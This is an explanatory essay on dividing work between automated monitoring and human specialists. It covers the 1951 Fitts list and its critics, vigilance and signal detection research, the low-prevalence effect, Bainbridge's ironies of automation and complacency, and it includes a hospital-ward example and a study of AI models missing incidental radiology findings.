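# Dividing work between automated monitoring and human specialists

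## The proposed division of work and where it comes from

Function allocation means deciding which tasks in a system go to people and which go to machines. It is a question in human factors, the study of how people and equipment perform together. It arises wherever a process can go badly wrong, for example in air traffic control, nuclear plants, hospital wards, or companies whose software agents act with little supervision. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, first asks whether complete automation is mandatory, for safety or a similar reason, and whether it is achievable. If the answer to either question is no, someone has to divide the work between people and machines.

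One proposed division gives continuous monitoring to machines and judgement to human specialists. An automated monitor (software or hardware) observes everything in a process without pause. It can raise an alert, block an action, or make a referral, which means passing a case to a person for decision. The people who receive referrals are domain experts and do not monitor the process themselves. They spend their time deciding what the system is supposed to achieve, how to interpret a context that the monitor's designers did not plan for, which evidence to believe when sources conflict, and whether to go ahead despite a risk that nobody can remove.

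This fourfold version appears to have no single author. The closest published relative is probably *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering by AI agents. It proposes that people resolve ambiguous requirements, judge how deployments turned out, define acceptable consequences and approve exposure, while agents do the routine triage and log analysis and generate the monitors. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review on machine learning in production, gives a similar list. It says human oversight matters most for high-risk decisions, ambiguous policies, unexpected model behaviour and cases where ground truth (a reliable record of the right answer) is scarce. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school, similarly advises senior leaders to "redesign roles around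 judgment, not constant monitoring".

Laboratories are starting to build systems that work this way. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that help run X-ray experiments. Validated scientific software checks the agents' outputs with little effort, and the paper recommends accepting low-risk decisions automatically while keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and judgement calls. An expert may still need to decide, for example, how to model the noise in a measurement. All of this shows that the idea is popular, but it is weak evidence that the division works, because most of it consists of recommendations, and the 2026 literature review leaves open the hard questions of what should trigger a referral, who should receive it, and how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

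Questions about a system's objectives, meaning what it is for, differ from questions of objective fact, many of which machines can settle. The security technologist Bruce Schneier draws much the same line in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. If software were demonstrably better than a doctor at diagnosing cancer from a test result, a patient would want the software, because whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact. He thinks it is still for people to decide what the right thing to do is.

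An example in Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* shows what goes wrong when nobody has settled the objective. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen relying on it would miss the deadline. Both reviewers have the facts right, so someone with authority has to decide what the chatbot should help the citizen do before either verdict means much.

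### The four judgements on one ward

In a hypothetical hospital ward with thirty beds, sensors on each patient send heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen to an automated monitor. The monitor works the same way day and night, comparing the readings with preset limits and alerting the staff when a patient seems to be deteriorating.

A patient with advanced cancer has agreed with her doctors that her care should now aim at comfort. When her oxygen falls, the monitor alerts the emergency team, which is correct by its set limits. Whether a fall in oxygen should summon anyone in her case depends on what the monitoring is for, and that can't be determined from the readings. A second patient is an example of the unfamiliar context. He has an implanted pump that pushes his blood round in a steady stream, so the monitor detects almost no pulse even though he is sitting up and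 talking. Its limits are designed for a heart that beats in the usual way, and a cardiologist has to work out which readings still mean anything.

A more ordinary example is conflicting evidence, as when a finger sensor shows dangerously low oxygen but the patient's breathing rate is normal, as was a blood sample taken ten minutes ago. Either the sensor has slipped or the patient has suddenly worsened since the sample. Risk acceptance comes up when the ward needs a monitoring bed for someone sicker. The patient now in it is probably well enough to move, but a small chance of a dangerous heart rhythm remains after every planned safeguard, and this is the residual risk. Risk acceptance is the decision to proceed despite that risk, made by a senior doctor with the authority to do so.

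Events will usually show whether the sensor has slipped and whether the man with the pump is stable or in trouble, so a hospital could test the proposal by scoring doctors and software against each other on cases like these. It could also score an estimate of the chance of a dangerous rhythm, but it could not score in the same way whether that chance is worth taking to free a bed, or whether comfort is the right aim.

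### The Fitts list and its critics

The idea that people should handle judgement and machines should handle routine work is much older than current AI. In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council published a report on a future national air traffic control system, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It contained eleven statements about what humans and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them in full. Humans appeared to surpass the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term store, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. Machines' apparent strengths included responding quickly to control signals, performing repetitive routine tasks, reasoning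 deductively and doing many different things at once. Read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator.

The fourfold proposal comes fairly directly from this. Continuous monitoring is repetitive and means attending to many things at once, while the four judgements draw on improvisation, induction and judgement. The proposal also comes from the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider's idea of "man-computer symbiosis", in which people would set goals and form hypotheses while computers handled the detail. *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025) recalls this idea.

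Such lists can go out of date. The 1951 report itself warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, put the list's eleven statements to 249 engineering master's students and, through a crowdsourcing service, to 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents rated machines above humans at detection, perception and long-term memory, the reverse of Fitts's view. The study's summary does not list improvisation, induction or judgement among the reversals. However, the survey measured opinions about machines, not their performance, and it predates the present generation of AI, so it is weak evidence for leaving judgement to people.

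A deeper objection concerns the assumption that a designer can move a task from a person to a machine and leave everything else unchanged. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, two prominent critics of the list, reject this as a "substitution myth". Dekker writes that using a computer's strength "creates new human strengths and weaknesses", often ones that no designer foresaw. On the ward, a nurse who takes readings by hand every few hours also sees the patient's colour and hears how the patient speaks. Once the monitor takes the readings, the nurse may lose the knowledge she needs to judge whether to trust the finger sensor. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* acknowledges the same difficulty with its own proposal, since automation can leave people with the rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them.

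Fitts and his co-authors anticipated much of this. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when they fail, warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose manual skill, and called for active human roles. Later researchers named two of the underlying problems. The vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare signals, and automation complacency is checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants.

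In *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, Robert Hoffman, Paul Feltovich and two co-authors (2002) tried to replace the 1951 list with an "un-Fitts list" that starts from what people and machines need from each other. It describes machines as having low sensitivity to context and as recognising change only within their ontology, the set of categories their designers gave them. Machines therefore need people to keep them aligned with the context, to stabilise them when the world changes and to repair those categories. People build machines to stay informed of ongoing events and to extend their own perception. On the ward, the cardiologist who works out new limits for the man with the pump is repairing the monitor's categories. The un-Fitts list accounts for the unfamiliar context better than anything in the 1951 list because it makes the specialist responsible for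 the monitor's fitness as well as for the case. It is still a list, though, and its description of sensitivity to context as "low" applies to the machines of 2002 and could become outdated, just as the 1951 entry on pattern perception did.

People still use the original list partly because it is simple and gives a definite answer. De Winter and Dodou cite a 1997 review in which practitioners used the Fitts list, or some variant, more than any other allocation technique. They also complain that theories of human-machine partnership do not determine whether to automate a given function and are hard to prove wrong. They defend the list by treating it as a scientific theory and judging it on criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and fit with the data. They argue that it does well because it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that designers automate what machines do better.

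De Winter and Dodou defend the list only as a theory that explains allocations designers have already made, not as a guide for new ones. Such a theory can correctly describe how engineers divide work even where the division works badly. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

### Three grounds for giving a task to a person

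Distinguishing the reasons for preferring a person makes much of the argument over these lists easier. The person may be more accurate than the machine, or may have information or authority that the machine lacks. Each reason needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one does not strengthen a case for human judgement that rests on another.

Whether people or machines are more accurate depends on the task and has to be measured. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) notes that autopilots hold heading, altitude and airspeed far better than pilots do over long periods, and argues that human expertise counts for more as uncertainty rises. Two accidents from 2009 show that this human advantage is unreliable. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost engine power, its captain decided to ditch in the Hudson River, and the aircraft's automatic trim and glide-speed calculations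 helped him do it. On Air France Flight 447, icing corrupted the readings that reached the pilots, who could not cope with the uncertainty, and the aircraft crashed. Both crews faced unfamiliar situations, so designers can't assume that a person will succeed in one just because the machine may fail.

Having information that the software lacks is a separate reason to involve a person, even one who reasons no better than the software. Cummings gives the example of an automated route planner, which finds the quickest path using the variables its designers included. If it has no data about an accident or a storm, a dispatcher who has heard the news can find a better route with ordinary reasoning. The planner could instead be given the missing data, which would remove this reason for involving the dispatcher. On the ward, a nurse who knows that a patient has just climbed the stairs can explain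 a fast heart rate when the monitor lacks the data to do so, but an activity sensor might supply the same information.

Authority to decide does not depend on performance. Cummings sets out a well-known ten-level scale of automation that illustrates this. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. The suggestion could be equally good at both levels. Better software therefore does not by itself weaken the case for reserving a decision for a person on grounds of authority, although an organisation or a legislature may choose to move that authority.

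Authority that exists only on paper can weaken this arrangement. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), on systems that make machine evaluation cheap and abundant, borrows the distinction between formal and real authority from organisation theory. An accountable person who cannot see the grounds for a decision, or cannot effectively intervene, provides little assurance. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who says such a person may become a "moral crumple zone", a part of the system that absorbs the blame when the whole system fails.

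Of the four tasks the proposal gives specialists, deciding objectives and accepting risk are assigned to them mainly on grounds of authority. The other two, judging unfamiliar contexts and resolving conflicting evidence, are assigned on grounds of accuracy or information, so the case for giving them to specialists is only as strong as the specialists' measured advantage.

### Counting hits and false alarms

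This example uses invented figures to define the four terms needed to measure that advantage. Suppose the ward's staff review 10,000 past patient-hours, about two weeks with every bed full, and count each hour as one case. A case is harmful if the patient was actually deteriorating.

| | Harmful cases | Harmless cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alert | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Monitor stayed silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
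| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A hit is an alert on a harmful case, and the monitor scored 90 of a possible 100, a hit rate of 90%. A false alarm is an alert on a harmless case. There were 495 of those among 9,900 harmless cases, a false alarm rate of 5%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before anyone checks, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Alert precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be harmful cases: 90 in 585, or about 15%. In general, with hit rate *h*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

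alert precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

A monitor that catches nine deteriorations in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless hour in twenty still sends staff about 42 alerts a day, of which six or seven are real. Most alerts are false mainly because harmful cases are rare. If they were ten times rarer and the monitor performed exactly as before, alert precision would fall below 2%. At the original base rate, raising the hit rate to 100% would increase precision only to about 17%, whereas halving the false alarm rate would increase it to about 27%.

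The 10 harmful cases in the bottom-left part of the table also matter, because the monitor raised no alert for them. A specialist who sees only the 585 alerts can dismiss false alarms, and may do so very well, but she never sees these 10 cases.

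## Deciding who keeps continuous watch

Giving continuous watch to machines is probably the least disputed part of the proposal, mostly because people do it badly. Psychologists began to measure this weakness during the Second World War. British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that meant a German submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, they missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, which the psychologist Norman Mackworth carried out.

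### Mackworth's clock

In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the much simpler task that Mackworth used in place of the radar screen. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or on about 1% of movements. The ward example has the same base rate. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Another group watched for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. A further group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to expect more skips then.

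Mackworth reported in 1948 that people missed more skips after the first half hour and did not recover during the session. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while the National Academies chapter puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a slower decline up to two hours. A half-hour break restored performance completely, but the danger-zone briefing had no effect. Performance improved sharply after the telephone message, but it is hard to say why, because the message both interrupted the watch and urged more effort. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the call as an interruption and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. If they are right, telling staff how much the work matters won't help much on a long watch.

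Shorter watches help, but half an hour may be too long. The National Academies chapter cites a 1974 analysis by Teichner, who found that the decline is complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it comes in the first 15. A nurse who hands over after 30 minutes has already gone through most of the decline.

### Reluctance and loss of sensitivity

Mackworth measured the share of skips that people reported. That share can fall because a watcher gets worse at telling a skip from an ordinary step, or because she can tell them apart as well as before but wants stronger evidence before reporting a skip. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two explanations.

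Suppose a nurse watches the readings of all thirty patients herself. Each case leaves her with some impression of how ill the patient is. Her impressions of stable patients cluster around a low average and those of deteriorating patients around a higher one, with some overlap. She reports a case when her impression passes a cut-off. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, and her response criterion is where she puts the cut-off. If both sets of impressions follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, then

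d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The cut-off's distance above the average harmless case is −z(false alarm rate).

At the start of her shift, the nurse reports 90% of deteriorations and wrongly reports 10% of harmless cases. Later, she reports only 75% of deteriorations. The meaning of this drop depends on what percentage of harmless cases she wrongly reports by then.

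| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of shift | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 1.28 |
| Later, if false alarms have fallen | 75% | 3% | 2.56 | 1.88 |
| Later, if false alarms have not fallen | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 1.28 |

If her false alarm rate has fallen to 3%, she still tells ill patients from well ones as accurately as before and has only become more reluctant to report. If it is still 10%, her d′ has dropped to 1.96, meaning she has become worse at telling them apart.

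A watcher who is reluctant to report needs a reason to report more, such as an accurate idea of how often patients deteriorate or a lower penalty for false alarms. Encouraging more reports is a poor remedy for lost sensitivity, because it also produces more false alarms. With a d′ of 1.96, the nurse could get back to catching 90% of deteriorations only by wrongly reporting 25% of harmless cases. She needs a rest or a clearer signal instead. The National Academies chapter cites experiments in which stronger signals made detection both better and steadier over time.

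A manager who looked only at alert precision could also easily mistake the nurse's reluctance for improvement. At the ward's base rate of 1%, precision would rise from about 8% to about 20% as she became more cautious, but the share of deteriorations she missed would rise from 10% to 25%.

### What declines during a watch

Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens since they began using the theory. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the effect of time on watch to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a clock hand that occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. Klein and Feltmate trace the later debate. By 1977 John Swets, one of the theory's developers, had concluded that a stricter criterion often explained the whole decline in detections. Raja Parasuraman then argued that d′ falls only when events come quickly and the watcher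 has to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as when listening for a slightly louder tone among thirty a minute.

In 1995, See and colleagues revised the earlier view with a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variation in the data. The average effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and the vast majority of conditions showed a drop, so on this evidence real loss of sensitivity is common. In tasks where people compared each sight or sound with a remembered standard, the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

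In 2016 Thomson and two colleagues objected that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity could be an artefact of how d′ is calculated. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms even at the start. If a watcher becomes more reluctant to report targets, her hits fall but her false alarms hardly can, so the calculated d′ drops even though she sees as well as before. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. One group also saw decoys, words for animals without four legs, as often as real targets. When the researchers analysed only the responses to targets and decoys, they found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen.

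The average from See and colleagues may include some of this artefact. Critics replied that Thomson's group had overlooked much of the older literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

Lapses in attention can also look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity, because hits and false alarms both stop while the watcher isn't attending. Klein and Feltmate describe work by McCarley and Yamani (2021), who estimated lapses, criterion and sensitivity separately by measuring how responses changed with the strength of the signal, and found evidence for changes in all three. Another group applied the method to a larger dataset and found evidence for lapses in place of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that this doesn't justify ruling out such losses in every situation.

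An organisation that records only missed cases can't tell which of these problems it has. The ward would also have to count the nurse's false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht make the same criticism of vigilance research in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), since studies often report only the share of signals that people detect.

### Missing what is rare

People also miss rare targets when they have unlimited time to look. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for a target, misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing one dropped from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The skip in Mackworth's experiment was over in an instant. Screening images, by contrast, stay in view until the reader chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out.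 The same paper reports that North American breast screening finds cancer in three or four women per thousand, well below the target rates in most of these experiments.

This low-prevalence effect seems to come mainly from the criterion. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found roughly 40% of targets when targets appeared 10% of the time, and roughly 60% when targets appeared half the time. They wrongly reported a target on about 0.4% of empty displays in the first case and about 2% in the second. These averages give a d′ of about 2.4 when targets were rare and 2.3 when they were common, so sensitivity was almost the same even though people found a much smaller share of the rare targets.

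*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The shift towards a stricter criterion was very large, at 1.80 standard deviations, while the change in sensitivity was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The 1.80 is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

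The best evidence from working conditions comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months they added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. Experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in that session, where half the cases had cancer. By contrast, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare targets, even among novices, although the task may have been too easy to show one.

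Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger criterion shift in experiments that gave feedback after every image. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that an image was empty, and people probably learn to expect nothing. Wolfe's group had more success using short bursts of frequent targets and giving feedback only then. People became more willing to report targets and stayed that way when targets became rare again. Another idea is to plant test cases in the workload, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

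The low-prevalence effect is a fairly strong argument for dividing the work. In the ward example, 1% of the cases seen by a person who watches everything are harmful, compared with 15% for a specialist who sees only the monitor's alerts. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grows with the gap in prevalence, so the monitor's filtering should leave the specialist less biased towards dismissing a case. The size of this benefit is uncertain because few experiments have tested prevalence between 10% and 30%. The benefit also shrinks if harmful cases are so rare that almost all the alerts are false.

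### Depleted or bored

Theories of why performance declines fall roughly into two groups. According to resource theory, attention is a limited supply that watching uses up faster than it recovers. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to keep a person engaged, so her mind wanders or she responds without thinking. The difference matters in practice because a depleted watcher needs less to do, while a bored one might benefit from more.

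See and colleagues found that more demanding tasks produce larger declines in sensitivity, which favours depletion. The National Academies chapter describes experiments by Adams and his associates that point the opposite way. People monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, the decline began with the first signal.

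A recent experiment on feedback is also some evidence against a simple depletion theory. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute task, some with periodic reports on their performance. Sensitivity fell by a standardised 1.09 without the reports and 0.40 with them. Reading a score gives people little rest, so at least part of the decline seems to depend on how they manage their effort. But sensitivity still fell with the reports, so depletion may also contribute.

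Mind-wandering may also explain part of the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind-wandering, how often the T appeared added little to their predictions of who would miss it.

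Dewis and colleagues do not claim that mind wandering explains everything, and there are other reasons for caution. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets but could not randomly assign mind wandering, and people who suspect they have just searched badly may be more likely to say they were distracted. Their explanation also requires rarity to affect mind wandering. The statistical model that best fitted the missed targets did not include that effect, although another of their analyses found it. Mind wandering also raised false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers them. Both processes may be involved, and Klein and Feltmate similarly expect no single explanation to cover all the evidence on vigilance.

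### Whether experienced staff do better

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks that participants had no particular reason to care about. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) argues that the limits also apply at work. It cites a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and aquatic safety settings. Lifeguards' performance has declined after as little as five minutes, and experience reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

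Sharpe and colleagues also report that partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was often above 0.70 for time on task, and they conclude that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. This conclusion is too strong, because partial eta squared leaves out variation from other sources, such as stable differences between people.

They acknowledge the opposing view that laboratory results don't transfer straightforwardly and that experienced operators can compensate by using their knowledge of the situation and of procedures. Fisk and Schneider (1981), cited in the National Academies chapter, provide experimental support for this view. They trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and the trainees' performance then held steady throughout the watch. Performance declined only in tasks that still needed deliberate effort. A nurse might well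 develop that kind of skill for a familiar alarm pattern, but it is hard to see how she could practise several hundred times on a deterioration she meets twice a year.

Klein and Feltmate describe a further difficulty in settling the dispute. To estimate sensitivity (d′) reliably, researchers need tasks that produce plenty of false alarms, but people on a real watch tend to make very few. The tasks that measure sensitivity best are therefore some of the least like the work. Both sides could still accept the modest rule that an organisation should not rely on one person to watch for long periods for something rare and brief, unless it has measured how well its own staff do it. It can ask people to do short searches with a definite end, which the evidence gives less reason to worry about.

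### What a tireless monitor can miss

This shows only that a machine avoids a particular human weakness. Software with fixed limits applies them the same way in the tenth hour as in the first, however rare the harmful cases are. It may still detect those cases poorly if the limits were badly chosen.

A monitor can, for instance, miss things that nobody asked it to find. The ward's monitor has no sensor for confusion or a spreading rash, so it will never report either. An AI model may also leave out a danger that it has the information and ability to report. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure, and gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models almost always reported the dangerous finding when asked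 for all significant findings, but often left it out when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

In a second experiment, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models either to describe everything or to count the pairs of ribs. The models reported the star 79% to 96% of the time when asked to describe everything.

| Model | Reported the dangerous finding when asked about the nodule | Reported the star when asked to count ribs |
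|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 50% |

Success at the assigned task did not indicate whether a model had left out a dangerous finding. The two OpenAI models completed the nodule work-up in about 90% of cases but omitted the life-threatening finding in about 80%. Larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 reported none of the dangerous findings in its usable answers to the nodule question, though there were only nine comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 96% of them even when Shin forbade it to mention anything outside the assigned task.

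The objection that the models simply did as they were told is fair for another of Shin's instructions, which said to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Given that instruction, all four models left out every dangerous finding. The objection is less convincing for the request for a detailed work-up, which didn't forbid anything. Shin replies that people miss things in the same way, for the same reason. In an earlier study that Shin cites, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. So giving the watch back to a person with an equally narrow task would not solve the problem.

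The size of the effect in real use is uncertain. Shin generated the descriptions from templates, used two language models to score the answers, and tested objects that no real patient would have in a scan. A pilot with real chest X-rays gave results in the same direction, but the models' scores differed too often to give reliable figures.

A second model with a broader instruction may help. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the original descriptions and GPT-4o mini's nodule reports, and asked it to flag any critical finding the reports had left out. It caught the missing finding in all 24 cases, and raised three false alerts on 24 comparable cases with nothing dangerous to find. These samples are small. A checker that misses one omission in ten would have about an 8% chance of catching all 24 if the cases were independent.

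The false alerts would also matter more in practice than in the test. If 1% of reports left out something critical, only about one in 13 alerts from a checker with these error rates would be correct, and somebody would have to deal with the other 12.

A monitor can also get worse without any change to its software. Suppose the ward starts admitting patients on a drug that slows the heart, and this lowers every score the monitor uses by half a standard deviation. If the limits stayed the same, its hit rate would fall from 90% to 78% and its false alarm rate from 5% to under 2%, while its d′ would not change. Alerts would drop by more than half, and alert precision would rise from 15% to about 33%. Staff would probably be glad of the quieter ward, but the monitor would miss more than twice as many deteriorations. The reluctant nurse showed the same pattern, but rest won't fix the monitor, and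 the problem affects every bed on every shift until someone changes the limits.

A monitor can fail without anyone noticing, because if the software crashes or keeps repeating the last normal reading, the ward appears to be full of stable patients. A nurse asked to watch for this would have the same kind of task as the people in Mackworth's experiment, but the failures would be far rarer than the skips they watched for. The ward could instead have the monitor send a signal every minute to a separate device, which sounds an alarm when the signal stops. That would catch a crash but not a monitor that is running normally on frozen data, so the device would also need to check that the readings are still changing.

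## What happens to people who supervise reliable automation

An organisation that automates monitoring also creates a new job, because someone has to notice when the automated monitor is failing. Supervising a monitor that is nearly always right is harder than it looks. Supervisors may stop checking it or believe it over better evidence, and over the years they may lose the skill they need to correct it.

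### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge set out most of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on the process industries with some examples from aviation. She argues that designers who want to remove operators because they think them unreliable also make mistakes themselves, and can remove only the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep the rest, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody has thought much about supporting. Typically, operators have to check that the automation is working, and take over or call someone more experienced when it isn't.

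Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without practice, and an expert who has spent years watching automation may perform like a beginner when she takes over. She will also find it hard to tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from her own clumsy control. Operators need more skill than normal when they take over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

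An operator who takes over from the automation has to work out what the fault is. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. She holds this knowledge mostly as predictions and plans, which take time to form, so operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has to act before she has had time to form these predictions and plans.

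People are poor at watching for rare faults, so Bainbridge left that job to an automatic alarm, then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, if a ventilator supplied more oxygen as a patient's lungs failed, her blood oxygen would stay normal and the monitor would show her as stable until the machine reached its maximum. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

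Bainbridge's most serious objection is that the operator has "an impossible task", which is to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better. If rules fully specify the machine's decisions, it applies them faster and more accurately than a person can, so nobody can check the decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject the machine's.

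Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and a handful of studies, and did not measure how quickly skills fade. Some of her argument applies less to specialists who handle referrals from automated monitoring. Her operators had to take control of a running process, often within minutes, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers without time pressure. A specialist with an hour to consider a referral has time to find out what is going on.

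The impossible task is also less of a problem when the specialist contributes something the machine lacks. For example, a doctor can decide that a patient's care should aim at comfort without having to check the monitor's calculations. Checking an answer is also sometimes much easier than finding it, as when a nurse looks at a patient's finger to see whether the sensor has slipped. The objection applies most strongly to a specialist whose only role is to approve conclusions that the machine reaches more accurately than she does.

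### Complacency in a flight simulator

In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation kept an aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The system missed some malfunctions, which the volunteers had to spot and correct.

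For some volunteers, the system corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%. For others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant system detected about 33% of the malfunctions it failed to correct, compared with about 82% for people whose system varied. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to monitor the system. They detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. People could evidently see the failures when they looked, so the results in the first experiment were probably poor because the volunteers were attending to the manual tasks. This is fairly encouraging for specialists who only monitor, but almost everyone on a ward has other work.

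The experiment does not justify making a monitor erratic. Bainbridge had already considered making failures more common to keep operators alert, but objected that operators would stop trusting the system. The experiment also differs from most real supervision because even the better system missed one malfunction in eight. A ward would probably replace a monitor that failed that often, and people who watch a far more reliable system for years may not behave like volunteers in a simulator.

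The complacency effect may not require a careless attitude, despite its name. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduced the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of occasionally handing control back to the operator. Ordinary learning might therefore produce the same pattern in people, but a simulation that fits known results does not show that people work the same way.

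### Following the machine against the evidence

Complacency concerns how often a person checks, while automation bias concerns how she responds to the machine's cues. Automation bias can cause errors of commission, where she follows a wrong instruction despite available information that contradicts it. It can also cause errors of omission, where she fails to act because the machine gave no alert, even though other information showed that she should. On the ward, each of the ten deteriorations that the monitor missed could lead to an error of omission.

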